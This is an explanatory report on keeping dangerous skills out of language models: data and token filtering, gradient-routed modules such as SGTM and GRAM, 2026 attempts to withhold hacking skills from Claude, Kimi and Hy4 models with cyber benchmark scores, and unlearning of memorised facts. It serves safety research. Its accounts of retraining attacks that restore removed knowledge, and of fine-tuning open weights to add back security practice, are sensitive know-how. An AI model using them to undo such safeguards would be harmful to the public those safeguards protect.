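- With removal, a placeholder also takes the place of each of those tokens, so the model doesn't read them either. The cost is that the rest of the sentence makes less sense.

Rathi and Radford trained models of 521 million parameters, varying the share of tokens filtered from 3% to 50%. When token and document filters worsened predictions on medical papers by the same amount, the token filters worsened predictions on biology papers less.

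They also trained a series of models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering worked better as the models grew. On medical text, their largest model with token removal was only as good as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. The 1/7,000 figure needs some caution because it seems to depend on extending the trend line below the smallest model they trained. Compute in this kind of training grows roughly with the square of model size, so the largest model used only about 900 times as much as the smallest.

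Other results don't have this problem. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. The token-filtered models answered common health questions correctly a tenth as often, as judged by another language model. Token filtering also resisted retraining ten times as well as a leading unlearning method.

In this experiment, token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered models did, so their lack of medical knowledge didn't stop them from recognising which questions to refuse.

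### Giving a capability its own weights

Filtering gives every user the same reduced model. A developer who wants to provide virology knowledge to virologists but not to the public would need to train two models, and more for each additional subject. Gradient routing aims to provide these different versions from a single training run.

Each step of training has a forward pass, in which the model predicts the text, and a backward pass, in which the training software computes the gradients and updates the weights. Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes the backward pass. If the text has a label such as "biology", the software updates only a reserved part of the network.

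Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking (SGTM). In every layer they reserve a few MLP units and attention heads (the parts that carry information from one token to another) for the unwanted subject. What happens next depends on the label:

| Text | Weights that make the prediction | Weights that training updates |
|---|---|---|
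| Labeled as the unwanted subject | All | Reserved only |
| Labeled as something else | General only, with the reserved ones set to zero | General only |
| No label | All | All |

After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. The training in the middle row prepares the model for this because it trains the general weights to work without the reserved ones.

The original method, from Cloud's team, blocked the gradient at the activations, which also changed the gradients of weights elsewhere in the network and let some knowledge of the unwanted subject leak into the general weights. SGTM instead computes all the gradients as usual, then sets those of the general weights to zero just before the update.

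Shilov and colleagues tested SGTM on a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which dropped biology articles, and a strict filter, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. At any given level of general performance, SGTM left the model worse at biology than either filter did. Training with SGTM took about 6% more compute to reach the same general performance.

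They then retrained the models on biology and counted how much text it took to bring them back to the level of an ordinary model:

| Method | Biology text needed to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million tokens |
| Weak filter | 85 million tokens |
| Strict filter | 92 million tokens |
| SGTM | 92 million tokens |

So deleting the reserved weights was as durable as never showing the model the articles, at least at this small size.

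Deletion works much better here than editing a finished model does, and *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence that much of the difference comes from knowing which weights to change. The researchers continued training open models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and let each group's details update only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights, so they knew where the details were. Leading unlearning methods made the models stop giving out the details but mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks could bring the details back. When the researchers restricted a simple gradient method to the right weights, it erased the details and the erasure held up. A developer who routes gradients knows which weights those are because they chose them in advance, unlike one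 who edits an ordinary model.

### Modules that switch on and off

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several subjects at once, and keeps the reserved weights instead of deleting them. The method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), is meant to let a developer decide which skills the model has for each user.

In an ordinary model, every layer has one MLP block. A GRAM layer has a large core MLP and several much smaller auxiliary modules, one for each removable subject. The layer's output is

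h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in),

where h_in is the input, E₁ is the core, E₂ to E_N are the modules, and each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. Everything that the subjects share, such as the attention heads, counts as part of the core.

During training, the label on each batch of text determines what runs and what learns:

- **Core batches** contain general text. The core runs and updates every time. With probability p_cr, one randomly chosen module also runs and updates.
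- **Auxiliary batches** contain text on one removable subject. The core and the matching module both run. The module always updates, and the core updates only with probability p_as.

In the main experiment, every virology batch trained the virology module, and because p_as was 0.5, about half of them also trained the core. Because p_cr was 0.2, about 20 out of 100 core batches also trained one of the four modules. Without those core batches, the modules would never have been trained on general text, and switching one on could make the model worse at everything else.

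When the model is used, the developer sets m to 1 for the modules that the user is allowed and to 0 for the rest. This is ablation, but it takes effect immediately and the developer can reverse it. A hospital laboratory and a member of the public could use the same stored model with different modules switched on. If the developer publishes the weights, however, they have to leave the restricted modules out of the download, since anyone who had them could switch them on.

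In a small demonstration with children's stories, alien encounters were one of four removable topics. The researchers gave the model the opening of a story in which a boy wakes before dawn to a strange whirring noise outside. The model continued the story with the boy finding a small glowing alien in the yard when the alien module was on. With the module off, he looks out of the window and sees tiny robots working in the fields.

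### The compute ratio

To say how much of a skill is missing, Roland and colleagues compare each model with a baseline, an ordinary model trained on everything. They ask how far through its training the baseline was when it was equally good at predicting text on the subject. For a model M and a subject D,

CR(M, D) = L⁻¹(loss of M on D) / L⁻¹(final loss of the baseline on D).

L(s) is the baseline's loss on the subject after s training steps, and L⁻¹ gives the number of steps the baseline needs to reach a given loss. The team measures the baseline's loss about 100 times during training and fits the curve L(s) = A(s + s₀)^−α, with separate values of A, s₀ and α for each subject.

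Here is an example with invented numbers:

1. Suppose the curve for virology is L(s) = 7.536 × s^−0.1, with s₀ = 0, and the baseline trains for 10,000 steps. Its final loss is 7.536 × 0.398, or 3.00.
2. The developer switches off GRAM's virology module and measures a loss of 3.15 on virology papers.
3. The baseline had a loss of 3.15 at step (7.536/3.15)^10, which is about 6,140.
4. The compute ratio is 6,140/10,000, or 0.61.

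The reduced model is therefore as good at predicting virology papers as the baseline was 61% of the way through its training. Its loss is only 5% higher than the baseline's final loss, but late in training even a small improvement takes a lot of compute. If its loss were 10% higher than the baseline's, at 3.30, the ratio would be 0.39.

The ratio should be 1 or more on subjects the model is meant to keep. On removed subjects it would ideally be 0, but no sensible method achieves this, because a model that has never seen a virology paper can still predict much of one from its general knowledge of English. A ratio of 0.61 therefore doesn't mean that 61% of the virology is left, and the useful comparison is with models trained on filtered data. In the children's story experiment, those models scored 0.78 on the removed topics and GRAM scored 0.77.

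GRAM lets auxiliary text train the core because this improves the core, though it also makes removal less complete. In the story experiment, setting p_as to 0 gave ratios of 0.90 on general stories and 0.69 on removed topics. Setting it to 1 gave 0.97 and 0.89, and a short retraining attack then raised the ratio on removed topics to 0.97.

### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters and four removable subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised code. The core data was about 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, other code and general scientific papers. Each removable subject had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. The general papers were included so that the core would learn what a scientific paper looks like and the measured effect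 of the modules would not include this.

Roland and colleagues tested five versions of the model, one with the core alone and four with one module added. Filtering needed a separate training run for each version, while GRAM produced all five from a single run that used the same compute as the baseline. GRAM's average ratios were close to filtering's on general text, retained subjects and removed subjects.

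The team then tried to restore the model's knowledge of the removed subjects by fine-tuning on 512 passages from each, for up to 200 passes. MaxEnt, the unlearning method that pushes predictions towards uniform guessing, had looked good before this attack, which reversed most of its effect. GRAM resisted the attack about as well as filtering did. The attack used only half a million tokens per subject, while the *Deep Ignorance* attack used roughly 300 times as much distinct text. Roland and colleagues say a larger attack should recover part of the skill even from filtered models.

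A simpler method did about as well as GRAM. It trains a core model on filtered data, freezes it, and then trains a small add-on for each subject using a common technique called LoRA. GRAM did better when the researchers switched on all four subjects together. Its virology score held steady, while LoRA's scores fell. If any combination of modules works, four modules give 16 versions of the model, which would take 16 training runs to produce by filtering. The researchers could also turn a module partly on by multiplying its output by a number between 0 and 1, which raised or lowered the skill smoothly without affecting general performance.

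The researchers repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with more training text for the larger models. They tested only the version that keeps virology and drops the other three subjects. As the models grew, filtering and GRAM both left a wider gap on the dropped subjects, and GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size. The gap probably widens because a small model mostly learns general features of language, which it can pick up from any text, while a larger model has room to learn the subject itself and so loses more when the subject is missing.

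Resistance to retraining also seemed to improve with model size, but some of that improvement comes from the test. The attack used half a million tokens at every size, which was about 22% of the amount of text the smallest model had seen on each subject and only about 0.2% for the largest. The two largest sizes also had only one training run each. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM's virology score was higher than the trend predicted because the team had changed how it combined gradients without adjusting another setting to match. A dotted line on their graph marks their guess at the correct value.

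### When the labels are wrong or missing

All of these methods depend on correctly identifying what each text is about. Shilov and colleagues report that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Hazardous knowledge can also appear outside scientific papers, such as in forum posts, but nearly all the expert-labeled examples were papers. O'Brien and colleagues therefore added rewritten versions of the papers, and web documents that a language model had labeled.

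Roland and colleagues tried a much harsher case, in which half of the training text had no label. They used models with 400 million parameters. Filtering treated the unlabeled half as general text, and so did LoRA. GRAM ran and updated the core and every module on it. With all four subjects switched off, the compute ratios were:

| Method | Removed subjects | General text |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.60 | 0.96 |
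| Filtering | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| LoRA | 0.85 | not given |

GRAM removed far more, though general performance fell a little. To get this result, the team had to shrink the modules to about an eighth of their usual relative size and make the core slightly smaller, so a developer couldn't assume that the settings from the main experiment would work as well.

Missing labels hurt filtering because every document that gets past the filter trains the whole model. Learning also has diminishing returns, so half of the documents on a subject teach the model much more than half of what it would learn from all of them. GRAM also lets unlabeled documents train the whole model, but by then the module may already be providing most of the model's knowledge of the subject.

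A model with two weights shows how this could happen. Its answer to a virology question is c + m, where c is a weight in the core and m is a weight in the virology module. Both start at 0, and the right answer is 1. Each training document moves the weights it can update by a small fraction of the remaining error, 1 − c − m.

- With filtering there is no module. The labeled documents are gone, but the unlabeled ones keep pushing c up until it reaches 1. The model has learned its virology in full.
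- With routing, a labeled document moves only m, and an unlabeled one moves c and m equally. If the two kinds alternate, m gets two moves for every one that c gets. The error disappears when m is 2/3 and c is 1/3, and both weights stop there. Switching off the module leaves 1/3.

The module's share is even larger if it starts learning before the first unlabeled document arrives. If m is already 0.9 by then, c can never exceed 0.05.

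Researchers call this effect absorption. Shilov and colleagues found signs of it in small models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. Unlabeled Spanish stories still mostly updated the weights reserved for Spanish, and less Spanish leaked into the general weights as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. With filtering, even a few missed stories made the removal much weaker. Roland and colleagues think absorption also explains their result but haven't tested that directly.

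Developers can compensate for poor labels when filtering data by lowering the threshold for removal, though this also discards more harmless text. Rathi and Radford found that a low-quality classifier can still be very effective this way, given enough training compute.

### What could still go wrong

Some skills may be too entangled for any of these methods to separate. Much of the knowledge needed to make a vaccine is also useful for making a biological weapon, and no choice of modules can remove a fact for one use and keep it for the other. GRAM's modules are also divided by subject, which is broader than a dangerous skill, so switching off virology removes harmless virology too.

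Nobody knows yet how GRAM behaves at the scale of the leading commercial models. The trends up to 5 billion parameters are encouraging, but Roland and colleagues haven't shown that these trends continue in larger models. They also admit that developers may not want the extra complexity in their training systems. Their scores measure how well a model predicts text, which is usually a good guide to its abilities but doesn't directly test whether it can do a virology task.

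The effect of later training is also unknown. Commercial models get a lot of fine-tuning after pre-training, which could strengthen or erode the separation between core and modules. For instance, if the fine-tuning examples include some virology and all the weights update, part of the subject could end up in the core. One kind of later training, teaching the model to refuse, worked well on Rathi and Radford's filtered models, but those models had no modules to keep separate.

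## What happened when developers held hacking skills back from released models?

In 2026 several companies tried to hold hacking skills back from commercial models, using simpler methods than gradient routing. Anthropic tried to reduce these skills in one model during training, but did not explain how, and trained a later model without any hacking tasks. Two Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and Tencent, filtered their training data.

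Hacking involves finding a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and building an exploit, which turns that flaw into a working attack. Models can be much better at one than the other. Defenders need to find vulnerabilities as much as attackers do, because they can't repair a flaw they don't know about.

### Claude Opus 4.7

In April 2026, only selected partners could use Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model, and only for defensive work. Anthropic limited access to keep attackers from using the model's hacking skills. On April 16 it released a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7, to everyone. The company said it had experimented during training with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning to lower them more than its other abilities. Bathgate, in *We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities*,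 could not remember another developer deliberately weakening one of its leading models.

Whatever Anthropic did to Opus 4.7's hacking skills didn't stop the model from improving at programming. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* gives its score on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, as 64.3%, up from 53.4% for Opus 4.6.

It is much harder to tell whether Opus 4.7's hacking skills went down. Anthropic said they were "not as advanced" as those of Mythos Preview, but Mythos Preview was also well ahead in programming, at 77.8%, so one would expect a gap in hacking even without the reduction. The useful comparison would be with a version of Opus 4.7 trained without the reduction, but Anthropic doesn't seem to have published one. Anthropic also added filters that block high-risk requests, so a user who got no help with an attack couldn't tell whether the model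 lacked the skill or a filter had blocked the request.

### Claude Opus 5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on July 24. Its *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, states that Anthropic did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks. Any skill the model has at them probably comes from general improvement.

This withholds less than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. Anthropic describes some general cleaning and filtering of its training data, but doesn't claim to have removed text about hacking. Opus 5 was therefore presumably trained on a lot of text about hacking, but given little or no deliberate practice at it. That makes it a good test of residual competence, because it shows how well a strong programming model can hack after learning about it only from text.

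Anthropic compared it with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and with Mythos 5, a model that the company does not offer to the general public. The company turned off its safeguards for these tests, so the scores reflect ability and not refusals. Four of the tests were:

- **OSS-Fuzz** covers about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects. The model has to find a flaw in fully patched software, without hints about where to look, and take it as far towards an exploit as it can.
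- **Firefox 147** gives the model 50 groups of known crashes in an old version of the browser. It gets five attempts at each, or 250 trials in all, to build a full exploit. The test leaves out some of the browser's usual defences.
- **ExploitBench** uses 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and counts how many of 16 steps towards an exploit the model completes.
- **CyScenarioBench**, from the security company Irregular, tests whether a model can plan and carry out a long attack in a simulated network. Anthropic used nine of its challenges.

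| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| ExploitBench, steps completed | 40% | 70% | 78% | 79% |
| Firefox 147, trials with a full exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| CyScenarioBench, challenges completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |
| OSS-Fuzz, number of full exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

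The last column shows Opus 5's lead over Opus 4.8 divided by Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8. For Firefox 147 this is (52.4 − 8.8)/(88.4 − 8.8), or 0.55. Opus 5 was almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws, but well behind at building complete exploits. Even so, its success rate on Firefox was about six times that of Opus 4.8.

The 99% figure may overstate how close Opus 5 is to Mythos 5. If the remaining fifth of the OSS-Fuzz targets are much harder than the rest, the two models could have reached similar scores even if Mythos 5 is more capable.

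Anthropic also describes Opus 5 as nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws in the Firefox test, because the two models made at least partial progress in similar shares of trials (87.2% and 90.0%). But the test supplied the crashes, so partial progress there meant that the model had picked a usable one and begun to exploit it. The Firefox scores are more informative about how often a model finishes what it starts:

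| Model | Trials with at least partial progress | Full exploits | Share finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 172 | 22 | 13% |
| Opus 5 | 218 | 131 | 60% |
| Mythos 5 | 225 | 221 | 98% |

Most of the difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 was therefore in the last part of the job.

### The UK tests of Opus 5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran early checkpoints of Opus 5 (copies saved during training) on three cyber ranges. These are simulated networks in which the model must complete a long series of steps to get from a starting point to a goal.

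- "The Last Ones" simulates a company's network. Opus 5 completed it in 8 out of 10 attempts, about as well as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview.
- "Doing Life" is similar but has some basic defences. No model had completed it. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one step further than either Mythos model, although it completed fewer steps than they did on average.
- "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system. Opus 5 didn't complete it, and only Mythos Preview ever had, in 3 out of 10 attempts. On average Opus 5 got further than Mythos 5.

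AISI judged Opus 5 capable of attacking small company networks with weak security if it already had a way in. It judged the three models similarly capable of this.

The AISI result is surprising because Anthropic's own tests had put Opus 5 clearly behind Mythos 5. AISI builds its ranges around common weaknesses, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An attacker there probably needs patience and planning more than the ability to build new exploits against well-defended software, where Opus 5 was weakest. That can't fully explain the result, because CyScenarioBench also tests long operations and Mythos 5 led by 13 points there. One difference is that CyScenarioBench includes defensive monitoring that responds to the attack, while AISI's ranges only record suspicious activity.

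AISI's ranges are also small, and the early checkpoints may have differed from the released model. But the result suggests that leaving out hacking practice did little to limit at least one useful kind of attack.

Opus 5 developed hacking skills even though Anthropic had withheld practice in them, and the company evidently didn't rely on withholding practice to make the model safe. It put classifiers around the model to block offensive requests, much like those it used for Claude Fable 5, its most capable model for general use. It made an exception for finding flaws in source code, which programmers need to do to secure their own software.

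### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Classifiers of that kind wouldn't help Moonshot AI, a Beijing company that publishes the weights of its models, because users could run the models without them. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, it said it had filtered hacking material out of the training data instead.

Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that, according to Moonshot, the model's ability to find and exploit flaws rose steadily during the later stages of training. The company's researchers traced this to security material in the mid-training data, which a model reads between pre-training and fine-tuning, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. Moonshot removed both for the public release and kept the general programming tasks. Maier writes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose, though rewarding it for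 solving security tasks is fairly close to doing that.

Moonshot then measured the effect. Its in-house test, xdev-bench-hard, uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. A model gets the source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to build a working exploit. These are Moonshot's figures:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
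| GLM-5.3, a rival open-weight model | 57.1% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the filtering | 90.5% |

Without filtering, the score would have risen 57.2 points from one model to the next. Filtering reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

The effect looks a little larger when measured in other ways. The share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. Allowing three attempts also narrows the gap. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model with a chance p of succeeding on each attempt would solve 1 − (1 − p)³ of the tasks. Scores of 90.5% and 81.0% would then correspond to p = 0.54 and p = 0.43, a gap of about 12 points on a single attempt. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so this is only an illustration. The filtered model is still very good at the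 test.

The effect may have been small partly because Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so any security knowledge already in K3 was presumably still there. *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, started from random weights.

Moonshot's stated goal was modest. According to The Indian Express, the company aimed not to publish weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. By the company's own figures, filtering moved K3.1 Pro from just above to just below DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. That meets the goal, but a hacker who wanted an open-weight model would have lost very little.

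### Outside evidence on Kimi

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, noted at the time that nobody had independently checked the company's figures. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reported that Moonshot published the weights on November 4, so outsiders can now test the released version. They still can't compare it with the unfiltered version themselves, because they can't test that one.

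No independent test of K3.1 Pro's hacking skills seems to have come out in the month after that. ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reports that the model came first among open-weight models in Agent Arena, a ranking based on more than 17,500 sessions in which real users gave it long tasks. This result supports Moonshot's claim that it kept the model's general skills, but the ranking doesn't measure hacking.

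Two independent institutes, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the older Kimi K3, from before the filtering, in July. It scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for leading US models, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The institutes also tested it on The Last Ones. K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most cyber-capable US models reached 28.5, according to NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI.

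Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found K3 much more reliable in long operations than the open-weight models the company had tested before. But K3 had no verified successes on a harder set of challenges.

Forkast (2026) reports that the 32% score came from ExploitBench. Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro scored 74.7% on the same test. If both groups of testers ran it similarly, the score more than doubled in about three months, even though Moonshot had removed the security material from the new training.

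The same results support Moonshot's claim to be behind the best closed models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. On ExploitGym, a harder test with 869 real flaws, it scored 42.4%, while K3.1 Pro scored 20.7%. But Maier points out that Moonshot's figures for rival models come from a mixture of sources, including its own runs, so small differences don't mean much.

Moonshot's licence lets people train the model further, and someone could use that training to give it the security practice it missed. Few people could do this at home, because the full weights take up about 5.6 terabytes and even a heavily compressed version needs about 1.4 terabytes. A large company or a government would have the equipment. Nobody seems to have published a relearning test of the model.

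### Hy4 and Qwen

Tencent, the Chinese company that runs WeChat, released its model Hy4 on November 4. *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, by Sunil and Baptista in The Straits Times, reports that the company kept defensive training material on identifying and fixing flaws, but filtered out offensive material on building exploits, reverse engineering (working out how a finished program works) and penetration testing (breaking into a system to test its security).

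Tencent's own security specialists tested Hy4 and found no sign that it posed a higher risk of helping users break into software. The company gave no scores, and it isn't clear what it was comparing Hy4's risk with. Tencent promised to publish the weights later, with a report on its safety tests. There is little evidence about what the filtering achieved until outsiders can compare Hy4 with an unfiltered version, or at least test it on a public benchmark.

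Opus 5 was not deliberately trained to find or exploit flaws, but it became good at finding them and fairly good at exploiting them. A model that Tencent has trained to find flaws may similarly pick up some ability to exploit them, even if Tencent doesn't train it to.

Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba weakened the offensive abilities of the newest model in its flagship Qwen series and released it without its weights. Earlier Qwen models had been among the most downloaded open-weight models in the world. Keeping the weights private lets Alibaba keep its filters in place and stops anyone else from retraining the full model, but it doesn't change what the model can do. Ding and Anderson don't give measurements of how much weaker the offensive abilities became.

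These companies also had a legal reason to hold hacking skills back. In October, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed a ban on exporting AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure or government networks. Moonshot probably decided on its filtering before the proposal, since it announced K3.1 Pro only about a week later, but Tencent and Alibaba released their models after the proposal.

### What the comparisons can show

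Ideally, as with the Welsh models, the two versions in a comparison differ only in the withheld training. Let S(g, c) be the hacking score of a model with general ability g and cyber training c. Moonshot's comparison keeps g roughly the same:

S(g, unfiltered) − S(g, filtered) = 90.5 − 81.0 = 9.5 points.

This is the right kind of comparison, but the company that reported it benefits from the result, and outsiders can't run the test. The two versions may also have differed slightly in other ways, for example if Moonshot replaced the missing security tasks with other training tasks.

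Anthropic's comparison changes g and c together. Write O for Opus 5 and M for Mythos 5. The difference between their scores then splits into two parts:

- the effect of general ability, S(g_M, c_M) − S(g_O, c_M)
- the effect of cyber training, S(g_O, c_M) − S(g_O, c_O)

On Firefox 147, the two parts add up to 36 points. Separating them requires S(g_O, c_M), the score Opus 5 would get if it had received Mythos 5's cyber training. Anthropic hasn't published that score, so the missing training could account for anywhere from none to all of the 36 points.

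Anthropic rates Opus 5 and Mythos 5 as comparable at AI research, which suggests that they don't differ much in general ability and that training explains much of the gap in exploits. In chemistry and biology, however, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated tests, and Anthropic still concluded from other evidence that Mythos 5 was stronger. So Mythos 5 may be better at difficult specialist work in general, which could also explain its lead in exploits.

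### Does general ability bring the skill back?

On a pessimistic reading of these cases, a model that gets good enough at programming will learn to hack whether or not anyone teaches it. Opus 5 wasn't deliberately trained to find flaws, yet it matched Mythos 5 at finding them and was far better than Opus 4.8 at building exploits. The filtered K3.1 Pro solved more than twice as many exploit tasks as K3, which Moonshot hadn't filtered in this way. So a developer could withhold the skill from each new model and still release one that hacks better than the last.

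A more recent AISI test shows why this might happen, although it didn't involve models with reduced skills. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two general-purpose OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into a well-defended simulated network in every completed run. AISI hadn't planted a route for them to find. AISI says the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, much as a good engineer would with any unfamiliar system. The test had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But if a hard attack consists largely of general problem-solving, filtering out texts about hacking will leave much of the necessary ability in place.

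The optimistic view is that withholding hacking skills still delays the most dangerous step, which is finishing an exploit. Opus 5 finished 60% of the Firefox exploits it made progress on, while Mythos 5 finished nearly all of them. An unfinished exploit is much less useful to an attacker, and a delay gives defenders time to repair flaws, though nobody has yet measured how long the delay is. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material was "a good balance between cost and effectiveness", though not perfect.

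Both readings could be right, since withholding hacking skills can make a model worse at hacking than it would otherwise have been, even if the next model is still better. The evidence for the pessimistic reading is stronger for finding flaws than for building exploits, where the size and length of any delay are still unknown.

Some dangerous skills may not come back this easily. A model can practise hacking on an ordinary computer by trying something, seeing whether it worked and trying again. It can't work out an unfamiliar fact about a virus that way, so filtering may work better for biology. The results in *Deep Ignorance* support this, but they come from models much smaller and weaker than Opus 5 or Kimi K3.1 Pro.

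## What is left when an AI model loses its memory?

A model can't work out a stranger's birthday by trial and error, so it has to remember a fact like that or look it up. A system built on a language model has three kinds of memory:

- **Facts in the weights.** The model brings these to every conversation. Developers can remove them by unlearning, or keep them out of training.
- **The context window.** During a long task this fills up with open files, test results and the model's own earlier reasoning. The surrounding software removes text from it by clearing the session, dropping the oldest part or replacing it with a summary.
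- **Persistent memory.** These are the notes and records that the software keeps between sessions. Anyone who controls the store can delete them.

### One repair, three losses

Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice, and the owner gives an AI agent (a model that works through a task in steps, using tools) a week to fix the software. The agent reproduces the fault on Monday and rules out the database as the cause on Tuesday. On Wednesday it finds that the program resends a payment whenever the bank is slow to reply. It writes a fix on Thursday and tests it on Friday, saving notes every evening.

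If the software clears the context window on Wednesday afternoon, the agent loses the files it had open and its reasoning since the morning. It can reread the files and Tuesday's notes, so it loses only a few hours' work. Losing only part of the window may be more confusing, as when a bug in Claude Code kept clearing old reasoning.

If someone deletes the notes on Wednesday night, the agent is as good a programmer on Thursday as it was on Monday, but it doesn't know what it has already done. Some of its work survives in the project, such as the test that reproduces the fault, and the agent could probably use that to find the cause again. It would have more trouble recovering the ideas it had ruled out, because failed ideas leave few traces in the code, so it might well spend Thursday checking the database again.

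Removing facts from the weights leaves the agent its notes and its session, but it no longer remembers how the payment company's software works and may call functions that don't exist. The loss affects every session and every project. The agent could carry on with the manual in its context window, provided it can still reason about code after the removal.

### Separating recall from reasoning

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to delete only the parts a model uses to recite memorised text, then measured what else got worse.

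The method relies on curvature, which is how sharply the model's loss rises as the weights move from their current values in some direction. A memorised passage often depends on a direction that hardly any other text uses. Suppose such a direction has a curvature of 100 for one passage and 0 for 999 others, giving an average of 0.1. A direction that helps a little with every passage, with a curvature of 2 each time, averages 2. Directions used for recitation therefore tend to rank at the bottom when researchers average over a lot of text, even though each one matters a great deal to its own passage.

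For each weight matrix W that they edited, Merullo and colleagues took these steps:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of text through the model. Record the activations a that enter W and the gradients g that come back from its output.
2. Average the products aaᵀ and ggᵀ to get two matrices, A and G. Find the main directions of each (the eigenvectors), written v_j for A and u_i for G, and their strengths (the eigenvalues), μ_j and λ_i.
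3. Split W into components C_ij u_i v_jᵀ, where C_ij = u_iᵀWv_j. The estimated curvature of each component is λ_i μ_j.
4. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they add up to 60% of the total, and set the others to zero.

If the activation strengths are 9 and 1 and the gradient strengths are 4 and 1, the four products are 36, 9, 4 and 1. The first is 72% of their total of 50, so an edit that keeps 60% of the curvature would keep only that component and delete the other three.

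CIR, the unlearning method described earlier, also separates common directions from rare ones, but unlike this edit, it needs examples of what to forget. The team did use memorised passages to choose which layers to change, and picked three of the 32 in OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data.

Before the edit, the model could complete almost all of the test passages word for word. Afterwards it completed 3.4% of those from its training data and 16.1% of a set of historical quotations. A rival method, which had learned from examples which weights to switch off, got the first figure down to 6.0% but left the second at 60.0%. Other abilities fell much less:

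| Ability | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Comparing the second and third rows shows that the edited model could still find an answer in a text it was given almost as well as before, but had lost some of the answers it used to give from memory. The loss was greatest for rare facts. Accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78%, while accuracy at naming a country's largest city hardly changed.

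The drop in arithmetic is harder to explain. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same working as the original, ending in 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues can't say whether the original model had memorised sums like this one or calculated them with precise machinery that few other tasks use. Either way, a repair agent with this edit might reason correctly about a payment and still get the amount wrong.

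The separation is only partial, since at least about three-quarters of the factual recall survived. The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 19.0 to 22.8. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have fully removed any memories. They expect further training to bring some back, and shifting the position of the prompts doubled the average length of exact recitation, from 6.6 tokens to 13.3.

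### Keeping the facts in a database

Another approach is to keep facts out of the weights from the start. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) trained models to look facts up in an external database. Researchers now usually call these limited-memory language models.

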